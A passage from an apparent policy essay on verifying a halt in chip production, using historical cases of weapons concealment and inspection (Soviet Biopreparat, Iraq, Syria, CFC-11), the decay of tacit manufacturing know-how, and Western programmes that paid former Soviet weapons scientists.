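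By then, Biopreparat insiders had revealed much more. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a business trip to France. Western agencies already knew about some of the sites he described but had not understood that the sites belonged to a single huge programme. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the institutes. The Soviet hosts had cleaned up beforehand and still denied everything, but they had trouble explaining the test chambers and the amount of production equipment. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, the same year that President Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet programme had continued in breach of the treaty.

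Pasechnik's defection came about fifteen years after Biopreparat was founded, and it might easily have come later. Russia's later admission of the programme did not settle how much of it had ended. Russia let British and American experts into some civilian sites in the 1990s but never opened its military biological laboratories to them.

### Iraq

Iraq faced the most intrusive inspections since those in Germany. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council demanded that Iraq give up all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest. Their inspectors could go anywhere in the country.

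Iraq declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles but denied having any biological weapons or a nuclear weapons programme. In fact, it had been secretly working on uranium enrichment since the early 1980s, while IAEA inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites about twice a year and found nothing wrong. Some of the secret work took place in other buildings at a site the inspectors visited regularly.

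Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light within months once inspectors could search other sites. American scientists found traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had held at a nuclear site before the war. An Iraqi engineer defected and described the programme, and overhead photographs helped inspectors track equipment as Iraq moved it. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment out of a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. That September a team found files on weapon design in a Baghdad office building. Iraqi officials wouldn't let the team leave with the files, and the inspectors spent four days in the car park until the officials gave in.

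Iraq's biological weapons programme stayed hidden for four years, even though inspectors had visited its main plant, Al Hakam, in 1991. Iraq claimed that the plant made animal feed. The inspectors were suspicious but found no weapons there, so they asked foreign suppliers what they had sold to Iraq. They learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the food laboratories use to grow bacteria, much of it in 1988. Iraqi hospitals could have used only a tiny fraction of that, and Iraqi officials couldn't explain where many tonnes had gone.

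In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials evidently expected him to talk. They took the inspectors to a chicken farm with crates containing more than half a million pages of documents, blamed Kamel for hiding them, and admitted that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of the Al Hakam plant in 1996.

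UNSCOM's inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty, 690 tonnes of chemical agents, and hundreds of pieces of production equipment. But they could never account for all of Iraq's weapons, partly because Iraq had secretly destroyed many undeclared ones in the summer of 1991 to avoid being caught with them. No inspectors were present, and Iraq kept few reliable records. When its officials later insisted that the weapons were gone, they were largely telling the truth but had no good way to prove it.

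The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. Their absence broke the continuity of knowledge, the unbroken monitoring record that inspectors need to determine what a country has made. The American and British governments treated the gaps in Iraq's accounts as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in March 2003.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country. Its final report, issued in 2004 under Charles Duelfer, found no stockpiles. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and its ability to restart the programme had "progressively decayed" since then. The loss of Al Hakam had largely ended the biological programme. The chemical industry had kept more of its knowledge and could have returned to weapons sooner. The group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild once sanctions ended but had no written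 plan.

Iraq's government first hid large programmes from inspectors, who found them through defectors, documents and purchases. Later, the inspections and sanctions worked, but foreign governments didn't believe they had. A government that has cheated before can't expect others to readily believe it has stopped, and under a chip halt, one that had quietly scrapped its undeclared equipment might have the same difficulty.

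### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American attack. A few weeks earlier, sarin had killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The Syrian government submitted its formal declaration on 23 October, with help from OPCW staff (OPCW, 2023).

The first year of Syria's chemical disarmament went well despite the civil war. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission reported early on that it had inspected 21 of the 23 declared sites. Trapp (2015), in *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*, found that by September 2014 the mission had verified the destruction of 13 fixed and mobile facilities for making chemical weapons or filling munitions. Ships took the declared chemicals out of the country, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors eventually confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

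Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons program was incomplete. In April 2014, six months after Syria submitted it, the OPCW formed a team to investigate its gaps and contradictions. According to the OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team*, Syria later declared or acknowledged another production facility, four more research sites, research on five further chemical agents and several thousand munitions. The extra production facility was for ricin, a poison found in castor beans, according to a former US congressional staff member who followed the issue and is cited in Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares More Chemical Facilities*.

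Much of the suspicion that Syria was hiding chemical weapons came from laboratory samples. *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020), an article on the website al-Bab, describes how Syria first declared four chemical warfare agents and added a fifth after consultations with the OPCW. Almost three years into that process, inspectors' samples still contained four agents whose presence Syria had not adequately explained. Inspectors could use each result to ask Syria a specific question, but they couldn't use it to locate the rest of the material.

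The OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for dropping sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, three years after the declared stockpile had left the country. As *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out, the government had either kept some sarin or started making it again. Either way, the disarmament of 2013 and 2014 was incomplete.

The inspectors kept questioning Syria about its chemical weapons declaration but made almost no progress. By March 2021 they had held 24 rounds of talks with Syrian officials and still had 19 open issues, according to Arms Control Today's *Syrian Chemicals Stockpile Declaration Still Incomplete*. At the end of that year the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI counted 20 unresolved issues out of 24. In May 2026, 19 out of 26 were unresolved. The inspectors had settled a few issues, but new ones had replaced them. Abdulghany,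 in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, counts 20 amendments to the declaration by October 2024. An inspected government can survive for a long time by conceding small points without ever refusing outright.

After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), an OPCW report from May, states that the organisation had information that more than 100 others might have been involved. Its teams had visited more than 20 locations since March 2025, interviewed former weapons specialists and collected boxes of files. Laboratories found two chemical warfare agents in samples the teams took from decaying buried barrels. In March 2026 the OPCW announced that it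 was starting again with a reassessment of the whole programme, including a full inventory of sites, equipment and munitions.

The largest find came in May 2026, when inspectors searching undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria uncovered dozens of munitions, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said there were more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs and that the chemicals included ingredients for sarin, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

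The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that Syria had amended its declaration in June to include another production facility, a chemical used in making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The worldwide count of 97 declared factories had therefore been at least one short. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which the American delegate described as empty. Ibrahim (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency, in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, that this was the first destruction of declared chemical weapons the OPCW had verified in Syria since 2014. In early November an OPCW team identified what it believes is more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

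Member states have rewarded the new government's openness. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights until it met a list of demands, and in May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had not completed any of them. But members had already allowed the Executive Council to judge Syria on its progress instead, and the council restored the country's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

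Syria seems much more likely to have left things out of its original declaration deliberately than by mistake. Some omissions could have been honest, since armies do lose track of things in a civil war. But bad bookkeeping doesn't explain the sarin attacks of 2017, or why Syria so often admitted to things only after the inspectors had started asking about them. Abdulghany, who writes for a Syrian human rights group, thinks the May discovery proves that the declaration was a deliberate fraud, and Britain's delegate told the Security Council much the same. Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame and called for a careful, depoliticised examination of the findings.

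Syria's government is helping the inspectors, but Katoub doubts that the country will ever have a completely accurate declaration, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). Israel bombed suspected weapons sites after Assad fell to keep the contents away from extremists, and Katoub said the air strikes had made the search harder. Inspectors had to leave the country in March 2026 because of the US-Israeli war with Iran. The Syrian army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the OPCW.

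South Africa was an easier case because the government that opened its archives was the one that had run the programme. Syria's new leaders have to work out what their enemies did, and some of the people who know most about it are in detention. Inspectors doubted Syria's declaration within six months, but finding the hidden munitions took more than twelve years and a change of government.

### A banned gas in the air

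The most useful civilian comparison is CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to end almost all production by 2010, and officially they had.

The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere should have kept falling at a steady or faster rate as old foam and refrigerators released what was left. But in May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that atmospheric measurements showed the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The best explanation was that somebody was making the gas again, probably in eastern Asia.

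The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached Chinese foam companies. Eighteen of them, in ten provinces, admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the new emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. China's government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

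The illegal production probably lasted about five years before anyone reported it. That was quick for something no inspector was looking for, and detection was possible because the gas escapes, lasts for decades and spreads around the world. But measurements from the Asian stations could account for only about 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, and there were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

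### How the secrets came out

The table below shows which kinds of evidence mattered in each case. A dash means that kind of evidence played no major part. The times run from the start of the hidden activity to its exposure, except for Iraq and Syria, where they run from the start of inspections or from the declaration.

| Route | Germany | Biopreparat | Iraq | Syria | CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
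| People | Junkers, journalists, a member of parliament | Pasechnik and Alibek | A nuclear engineer; Hussein Kamel | Former specialists, mostly after 2024 | Foam makers who talked to investigators |
| Documents | Junkers' memorandum | – | Baghdad files; the chicken farm archive | More than 60,000 pages from the new government | – |
| Purchases | – | – | Growth medium for bacteria | – | – |
| Imagery | – | Showed sites but not their purpose | Helped to track nuclear equipment | – | – |
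| Physical traces | Hidden arms found in factories and depots | Anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk | Uranium on hostages' clothes | Chemical samples; munitions | Air measurements |
| Time to exposure | About 4 years | About 15 years | Months (nuclear); 4 years (biological) | 6 months to first doubts; over 12 years to the hidden munitions | About 5 years |

People were important in every case, and they could explain what a plant was for, which was often unclear from photographs and samples. But inspectors can't control when someone will come forward. Kamel fled because of a family feud, and Junkers wanted its money back. Inspectors have more control over the other ways of getting evidence. UNSCOM's work on growth medium is probably the best model, because the inspectors chose to investigate imports and got the evidence from sellers outside Iraq's control.

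All of these times probably understate how long concealment can last, because the table can include only discovered cases. If a government hid a weapons plant in the 1980s and nobody found out, historians would count it among those that kept their promises. The longest-running secrets here also came out when the governments keeping them were weakening or had already fallen, and a more stable government might have kept them longer. Some governments must also have decided not to cheat because they expected to be caught, but these successes for inspectors are missing from the record because the governments had no reason to tell anyone.

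## What know-how is lost when production stops?

Iraq's ability to restart its nuclear weapons programme decayed after 1991, even though nobody had destroyed its scientists' knowledge. People lose skills they don't use, and experienced workers retire, change jobs or die. A closed industry may therefore get harder to revive every year, even if all its drawings survive. Governments considering a halt would want to know how much harder, because demolishing a factory delays production longer if the people who rebuild it also have to relearn how to run it.

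Drawings leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people pass on by working together. Most adults can ride a bicycle, but few could write instructions that would let a beginner ride one on the first attempt. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, traces the idea to Michael Polanyi, a chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell".

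### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, argued that nuclear weapons could in a limited sense be uninvented, though people often say they can't be. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing and making a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as physics, and that people pass on this knowledge mainly by working side by side. If nobody designed or built a weapon for long enough, perhaps two generations, the last people with the skill would die without successors. The textbooks would survive, but a government that wanted the bomb back would have to do something like inventing it again. MacKenzie and Spinardi didn't discuss whether such a long pause was likely or desirable.

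The wartime history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gives some support to MacKenzie and Spinardi. Its founders already understood most of the relevant physics and expected the rest to be simple. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the design would be easy once there was enough nuclear material. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had about 3,000 technical staff, and many of its hardest problems had been in engineering. Some of what the physicists lacked may have been knowledge already written down in other fields, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede.

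They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield was within 25 percent of it. Designers relied on judgement to decide which results to trust. A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another thought about seventy. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a secret textbook but couldn't.

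Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress skills that only testing could maintain. But the minority who favoured a ban also thought judgement mattered, as did the laboratories' computing specialists, whom one might have expected to defend their programs.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's last body of evidence is the record of countries that built the bomb later. The table uses their dates.

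| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Very little |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | About 10 | Unclear |

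The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Officials questioned why the head of the Soviet design team needed the 70 people he asked for, but he ended up needing many times that number. In 1944, British planners envisaged an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952, the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. According to American officials, China later gave Pakistan a complete, tested design, and Pakistan still needed several years to master it.

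No later country developed a bomb faster than the United States did, which is surprising if a problem is easy once someone has solved it. But the development times include producing the nuclear material, which usually took far more money and labour than the design. The countries also differed in wealth and urgency, so the times can't show how long the design work alone would have taken. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every one of these countries succeeded on its first test, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of their argument that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge.

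Iraq's experience suggests that money can't fully replace skill. Iraq bought much of its specialised equipment from Western companies and collected the published science, but after about fifteen years it still had no finished nuclear weapon design. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this to a shortage of skilled people, although Israel had also set the programme back by bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

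MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge limits to their argument. A government starting again would know that the bomb works, so it could commit money with a confidence that the wartime scientists lacked. It could recruit people with relevant skills from nuclear power and conventional weapons. It might also settle for a crude weapon, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that this would take much less skill. Their argument also fits hydrogen bombs less well, since three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than it had.

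Mackenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction that would slow rearmament, perhaps for long enough that other governments would notice. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they add that making disarmament permanent is ultimately a political problem. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials, its institutions and what the weapons mean to people.

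### What the critics say

Dennis accepts most of this history but draws a more modest conclusion. A weapons programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but it won't necessarily stop. He values the delay mainly because it gives other governments time to think and act.

Dennis also points out that skills don't always stay tacit. When PCR, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it. If an industry's tacit skills became unnecessary in a similar way while it was closed, reviving it could take less skill than founding it did.

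Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argues that what counts as tacit knowledge depends on how people deal with one another and with their documents and equipment, rather than being a stock that sits in experts' heads until they die. An engineer who works with similar machines might be able to work from an old laboratory note that would mean nothing to an outsider. A retired designer might explain something for the first time because a younger colleague asked the right question. If Sims is right, a laboratory that keeps working on related problems can lose many of its experts and still recover what they knew, while a closed one would have much more trouble even if some of its experts were still alive.

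The best-known evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi is the Nth Country Experiment, which Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts. In 1964 American officials wanted to know how easily another country could design a bomb, so Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, recruited three recent physics PhDs who knew nothing about weapon design. They could use only unclassified sources. To run a test, they described it in writing, and an intermediary passed it to weapons designers, who calculated the result and sent it back.

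The three submitted a design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. A Livermore designer eventually told them that their bomb would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. Nautilus concludes that the real obstacle for a new nuclear state was the material, not the science.

This seems to show that a few capable people can replace lost design knowledge fairly quickly, at least for a simple weapon, though nobody tried to build the bomb. The group may also have relied on the tacit knowledge of the designers who answered their questions, who had years of experience in deciding which calculations to believe. A government starting again after two generations would have no such designers to ask.

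Livermore's own early history is sometimes cited for the opposing view. Its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but its first two tests, in 1953, both failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Dennis considers this an excellent example of how hard it is to build a weapon from documents. It seems like weaker evidence to me, because Livermore had deliberately chosen a new kind of design, and experienced people fail at new designs too.

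### Why a design is not a production line

A design describes the finished object, but a factory has to make it again and again, from materials that vary and with workers who come and go. The British scientists who came home from Los Alamos could explain how the bomb worked and list its components, but they didn't know how to make some of them, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi.

American weapons plants never managed to write everything down either. Workers learned to fill gaps in the specifications, and some of that knowledge stayed on the factory floor. Parts often picked up small nicks and scratches, and throwing them all away would have cost too much. So the plants sent reports on damaged parts to the laboratories, where designers decided which parts were good enough to use. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system.

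Even a perfect set of instructions would go out of date. Suppliers close, materials change slightly from batch to batch, and new safety rules forbid old methods. A plant that runs continuously can adjust to these changes one at a time, but one that reopens after twenty years has to adjust to them all at once. The United States has had this sort of trouble restoring production of plutonium pits, the cores of its warheads, and of a much less well-known component.

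### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for American submarine missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s and then closed the plant. In 2000 the government decided to make more so it could refurbish old W76s, according to a Los Alamos journal article described in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

By then the nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, no longer knew how to make Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left, according to congressional auditors quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*. As a result, according to the auditors' report, GAO (2009), NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year later than planned, and spent $69 million on Fogbank's production problems.

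Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* reproduces the Los Alamos article, which explains what went wrong. The new plant followed the old process but could not reliably make a good enough product. Investigators eventually found that the old process had depended on a property of one ingredient, and that modern suppliers had removed this property when they improved the ingredient. The original workers had never known that the property mattered, so none of them could have told the investigators the answer, though better records might have helped.

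Lost skill was only part of the problem with Fogbank. GAO found that NNSA had planned how to avoid delays with the material but failed to carry out the plan properly. A commentator at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that bad planning and management mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained staff. This argument mattered politically because supporters of new warheads and factories used Fogbank as evidence that the old weapons couldn't be maintained. In answers published by the Center, NNSA acknowledged that retirements had made the restart harder, but said that it had solved all the problems and that the new material was at least as good as the old.

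A year's delay and $69 million are modest for a nuclear weapons programme, but this was only one material, and NNSA had legal authority, plenty of money and access to every surviving record. A government reviving a whole industry would probably face many such problems. It could work on some of them at the same time, so the delays wouldn't simply add up, but one hard problem could still delay everything else.

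### Moving know-how to Stepnogorsk

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union instead had to move production know-how between sites while the people who had it were still working. After the fatal anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, it cut back the work there and continued it at Stepnogorsk, a Biopreparat site in Kazakhstan.

According to NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*, the authorities sent equipment and core specialists from Sverdlovsk to the new site from 1984 to 1987. By 1988 the site had developed its own version of the weapon, the deadliest anthrax agent in the Soviet programme. The work therefore took about four years, even with experienced people, existing equipment and a superpower's backing.

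Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, uses the Soviet and American programmes to argue that producing a weapon depends on how an organisation manages its people as well as on the information and expertise it collects. Her later book, discussed in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), explains why written procedures are hard to transfer between laboratories. Staff adjust the procedures and rarely record the changes, so a new laboratory usually learns a procedure from somebody who can demonstrate it. Secrecy makes this harder because people can't freely discuss their work. In the Soviet programme, rigid planning and political interference also encouraged staff to follow the "correct" procedure, and some faked results.

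Kathleen Vogel studied a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan and reached a similar conclusion in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*. Money, recipes and equipment were not enough without the skills that the weapons scientists had built up over their careers.

Western experts estimated that Stepnogorsk could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in ten months. Moscow kept several such plants in reserve for a war, and full production never took place. The transfer of know-how still worked, which suggests that a government can move an industry's knowledge if it moves the right people, though the process is slow even under good conditions.

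### How fast do factories forget?

Cases like Fogbank don't show how fast know-how generally fades. Economists have tried to estimate the rate from the records of factories that made the same product many times.

They start from the learning curve. In the 1930s the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed for each aeroplane fell by about 20 percent every time the total number built doubled. A simple learning curve treats this experience as permanent, so a factory that closed for ten years would reopen as efficient as ever. To allow for forgetting, economists replace total output with a stock of know-how, K, that shrinks unless new production replenishes it:

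K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here q is the number of units made in a month, and λ (lambda) is the share of know-how, K, that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the factory loses no know-how, and if it is 0.96, the factory loses 4 percent every month. Unit cost is proportional to K^(−b), where b measures how much experience helps. With b = 0.32, doubling K cuts unit cost by about 20 percent, as Wright found.

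Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple published the best-known estimate in 1990. They studied the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. They estimated that a yard kept about 75 percent of its know-how from one month to the next (λ ≈ 0.75), which would leave only 3 percent after a year without production.

In 2000 Lanier Benkard estimated a much slower rate of loss for Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. When orders fell in the 1970s, Lockheed cut production, and each aircraft began to take more labour to build. A simple learning curve can't explain that, because the total number built was still rising. Benkard's figures imply that Lockheed lost about 39 percent of its know-how a year, or 4 percent a month. In 2007 Peter Thompson used better data on the Liberty ships to estimate a loss of roughly 3.6 to 5.7 percent a month, far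 below the earlier estimate for the same yards.

The estimates can differ so much because the researchers couldn't observe forgetting directly and had to infer it from changes in productivity while people were still working. In the model, a factory with steady output eventually loses as much know-how each month as it gains, and its costs stop falling. This happens when the stock of know-how equals four months' output if λ is 0.75, or 25 months' output if λ is 0.96. If a shipyard's productivity levels off early, a researcher may therefore conclude that the yard loses know-how quickly. But productivity can also level off because the yard has run out of easy improvements or started building a different kind of ship. Thompson's work suggests that much of what Argote and colleagues had measured as forgetting was due to other changes in the yards.

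Suppose a factory with λ = 0.96 and b = 0.32 stops completely for two years. Nothing replenishes the know-how, so after 24 months 0.96^24, or about 38 percent, is left. Unit cost on reopening is 0.38^(−0.32) times what it was, an increase of about 37 percent. After a five-year stop, about 9 percent of the know-how is left, and unit cost has slightly more than doubled.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other estimates, with b at 0.32 throughout so that only the rate of forgetting changes.

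| Estimate | Monthly loss | Know-how left after 2 years | Unit cost after 2 years | Unit cost after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson, low | 3.6% | 41% | 1.3 times | 2.0 times |
| Benkard | 4% | 38% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Thompson, high | 5.7% | 24% | 1.6 times | 3.1 times |
| Argote and colleagues | 25% | 0.1% | 9 times | 250 times |

The 250-fold increase is hard to believe, because a shipyard that had been closed for five years could surely do better than that by hiring some welders. The slower rates are more plausible, but none comes from a chip factory, and applying them to a five-year closure is a guess because they also come from businesses that were still operating.

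Relearning takes time too. If the factory in the example had run steadily before its two idle years and returned immediately to its old rate of output, its costs would still be about 17 percent above the old level a year after reopening. In practice, it probably couldn't reach the old rate immediately, so it would relearn more slowly.

The model's rates probably look so fast beside MacKenzie and Spinardi's two generations because the economists measured how efficiently a factory makes something, while MacKenzie and Spinardi asked when people would no longer be able to make it without reinventing it. A loss of efficiency that doubled unit cost would badly hurt a commercial manufacturer, but a government that urgently wanted the product might pay.

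The model also makes every loss gradual, but a plant's staff may know 95 percent of what they need and still produce nothing usable until somebody finds the missing piece, as happened with Fogbank. Losses may come in steps too. If most experienced staff are in their forties when a plant closes, a government could call many of them back ten years later, but not thirty.

The model also leaves out efforts to preserve know-how without production. An owner can keep good records, film people at work, or retain a small team that makes a few units a year. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes a division that preserves and shares weapons knowledge, with a research centre for its historical records and new ways of teaching weapons work. Measures like these should slow forgetting, though perhaps less than their managers expect, because staff can grow more confident while their knowledge gets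 worse. The United States paused nuclear tests in 1958, and during the three-year pause some senior designers left, while those who stayed came to trust their computer programs more. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that a test after the pause showed the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected some of the weapons.

Finally, a reopened factory may not need to recover the same know-how it lost, contrary to the model's assumption. The rest of the world keeps learning while the factory is closed, and its new owners may find an easier way to make the product. By the mid-1990s anybody could cheaply buy a computer as fast as the ones American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. A government restarting an old programme would no longer need people to spend weeks doing its calculations by hand.

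## Did new jobs keep weapons scientists from selling their skills?

When a weapons plant closes, its specialists can lose their pay overnight and may badly need money, while their skills fade slowly and are still worth buying for the first few years. Governments have mostly responded with redirection, which means paying these people or re-employing them in civilian work so that they don't sell or reuse what they know. The largest attempt followed the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 and has cost well over a billion dollars.

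### The fear of 1992

The Soviet Union had several hundred institutes that worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) gives an estimate of 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists at these institutes when the country broke up, not counting thousands of junior staff and technicians. Many then lost their jobs or much of their pay. By early 1992, the United States and other governments worried that scientists struggling to support their families would sell their expertise to Iraq, Iran, North Korea or terrorists.

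The hardship lasted for years. Russian state funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, killed himself. According to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, his employees had gone unpaid for more than five months and were "close to starvation".

### How the money reached the scientists

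In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. A year later the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to open a similar body in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU). Both paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, such as developing cancer drugs or making nuclear reactors safer.

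Scientists applied through their institutes. Their own government had to approve each proposal and certify that the people named in it had weapons expertise before the centre passed the proposal to the donors. In Washington, officials and outside scientists checked whether the work was worth doing and whether it had military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team. There was never enough money to fund every proposal that qualified. Before one meeting in 2001, the State Department found that 92 of 148 proposals met its criteria, but it funded only 31.

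The centres paid people tax-free, directly into their personal bank accounts. A senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Most projects were part-time work. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, nearly half worked 50 days or fewer and only 207 worked 200 days or more. Even so, 50 days' work paid about $1,050, roughly what an average Russian earned in a year.

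The centres' staff, most of them Russian or Ukrainian, visited each project at least once to interview scientists in private and check their timesheets. Auditors from the US Defense Department also looked at a sample of projects. GAO reviewed 35 projects and found that the centres were following their own procedures. In the worst violation the Kyiv centre reported, a scientist charged for time he spent in hospital, and he paid the money back.

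But the auditors could look only at the projects, and they had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit. They had no right to know what a scientist did for the rest of the year. The agreements even allowed Russian scientists to continue nuclear weapons research for their institutes. Four biological institutes under Russia's Defence Ministry never submitted a proposal, so the programme didn't reach their scientists.

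The US Energy Department ran two programmes of its own. One of them, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, began in 1994. It topped up scientists' salaries and tried to turn their research into businesses. It eventually required each project to have an American corporate partner that matched the government's contribution in money, staff time or equipment. An early GAO review, summarised in Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, found that 63 percent of the programme's spending had stayed in the United States. The department later capped its own laboratories' share at 35 percent.

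The Nuclear Cities Initiative, which began in 1998, tried to create jobs in the closed cities where Russia designed and built its nuclear weapons. About 760,000 people lived in the ten cities, and about 122,000 of them worked for the main nuclear enterprises. Russian officials said they needed 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs within several years. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) found that the programme had spent $15.9 million by the end of 2000, about 70 percent of it in the United States, and was employing about 370 people. Most of the scientists among them still worked on Russian weapons and drew a government salary. About half of the projects weren't meant to create jobs for weapons scientists. Some of these delivered medical equipment or arranged school exchanges, which American officials hoped would attract investors, but none of the business people GAO spoke to said they would.

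The initiative did help turn some former weapons assembly buildings in Sarov into commercial space. It ended in 2006, when the agreement between the two governments expired.

### Did grants make scientists less willing to leave?

For about ten years, the donors had little evidence that their programs worked. Deborah Yarsike Ball, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, tried to provide some with a survey of Russian scientists, published in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005).

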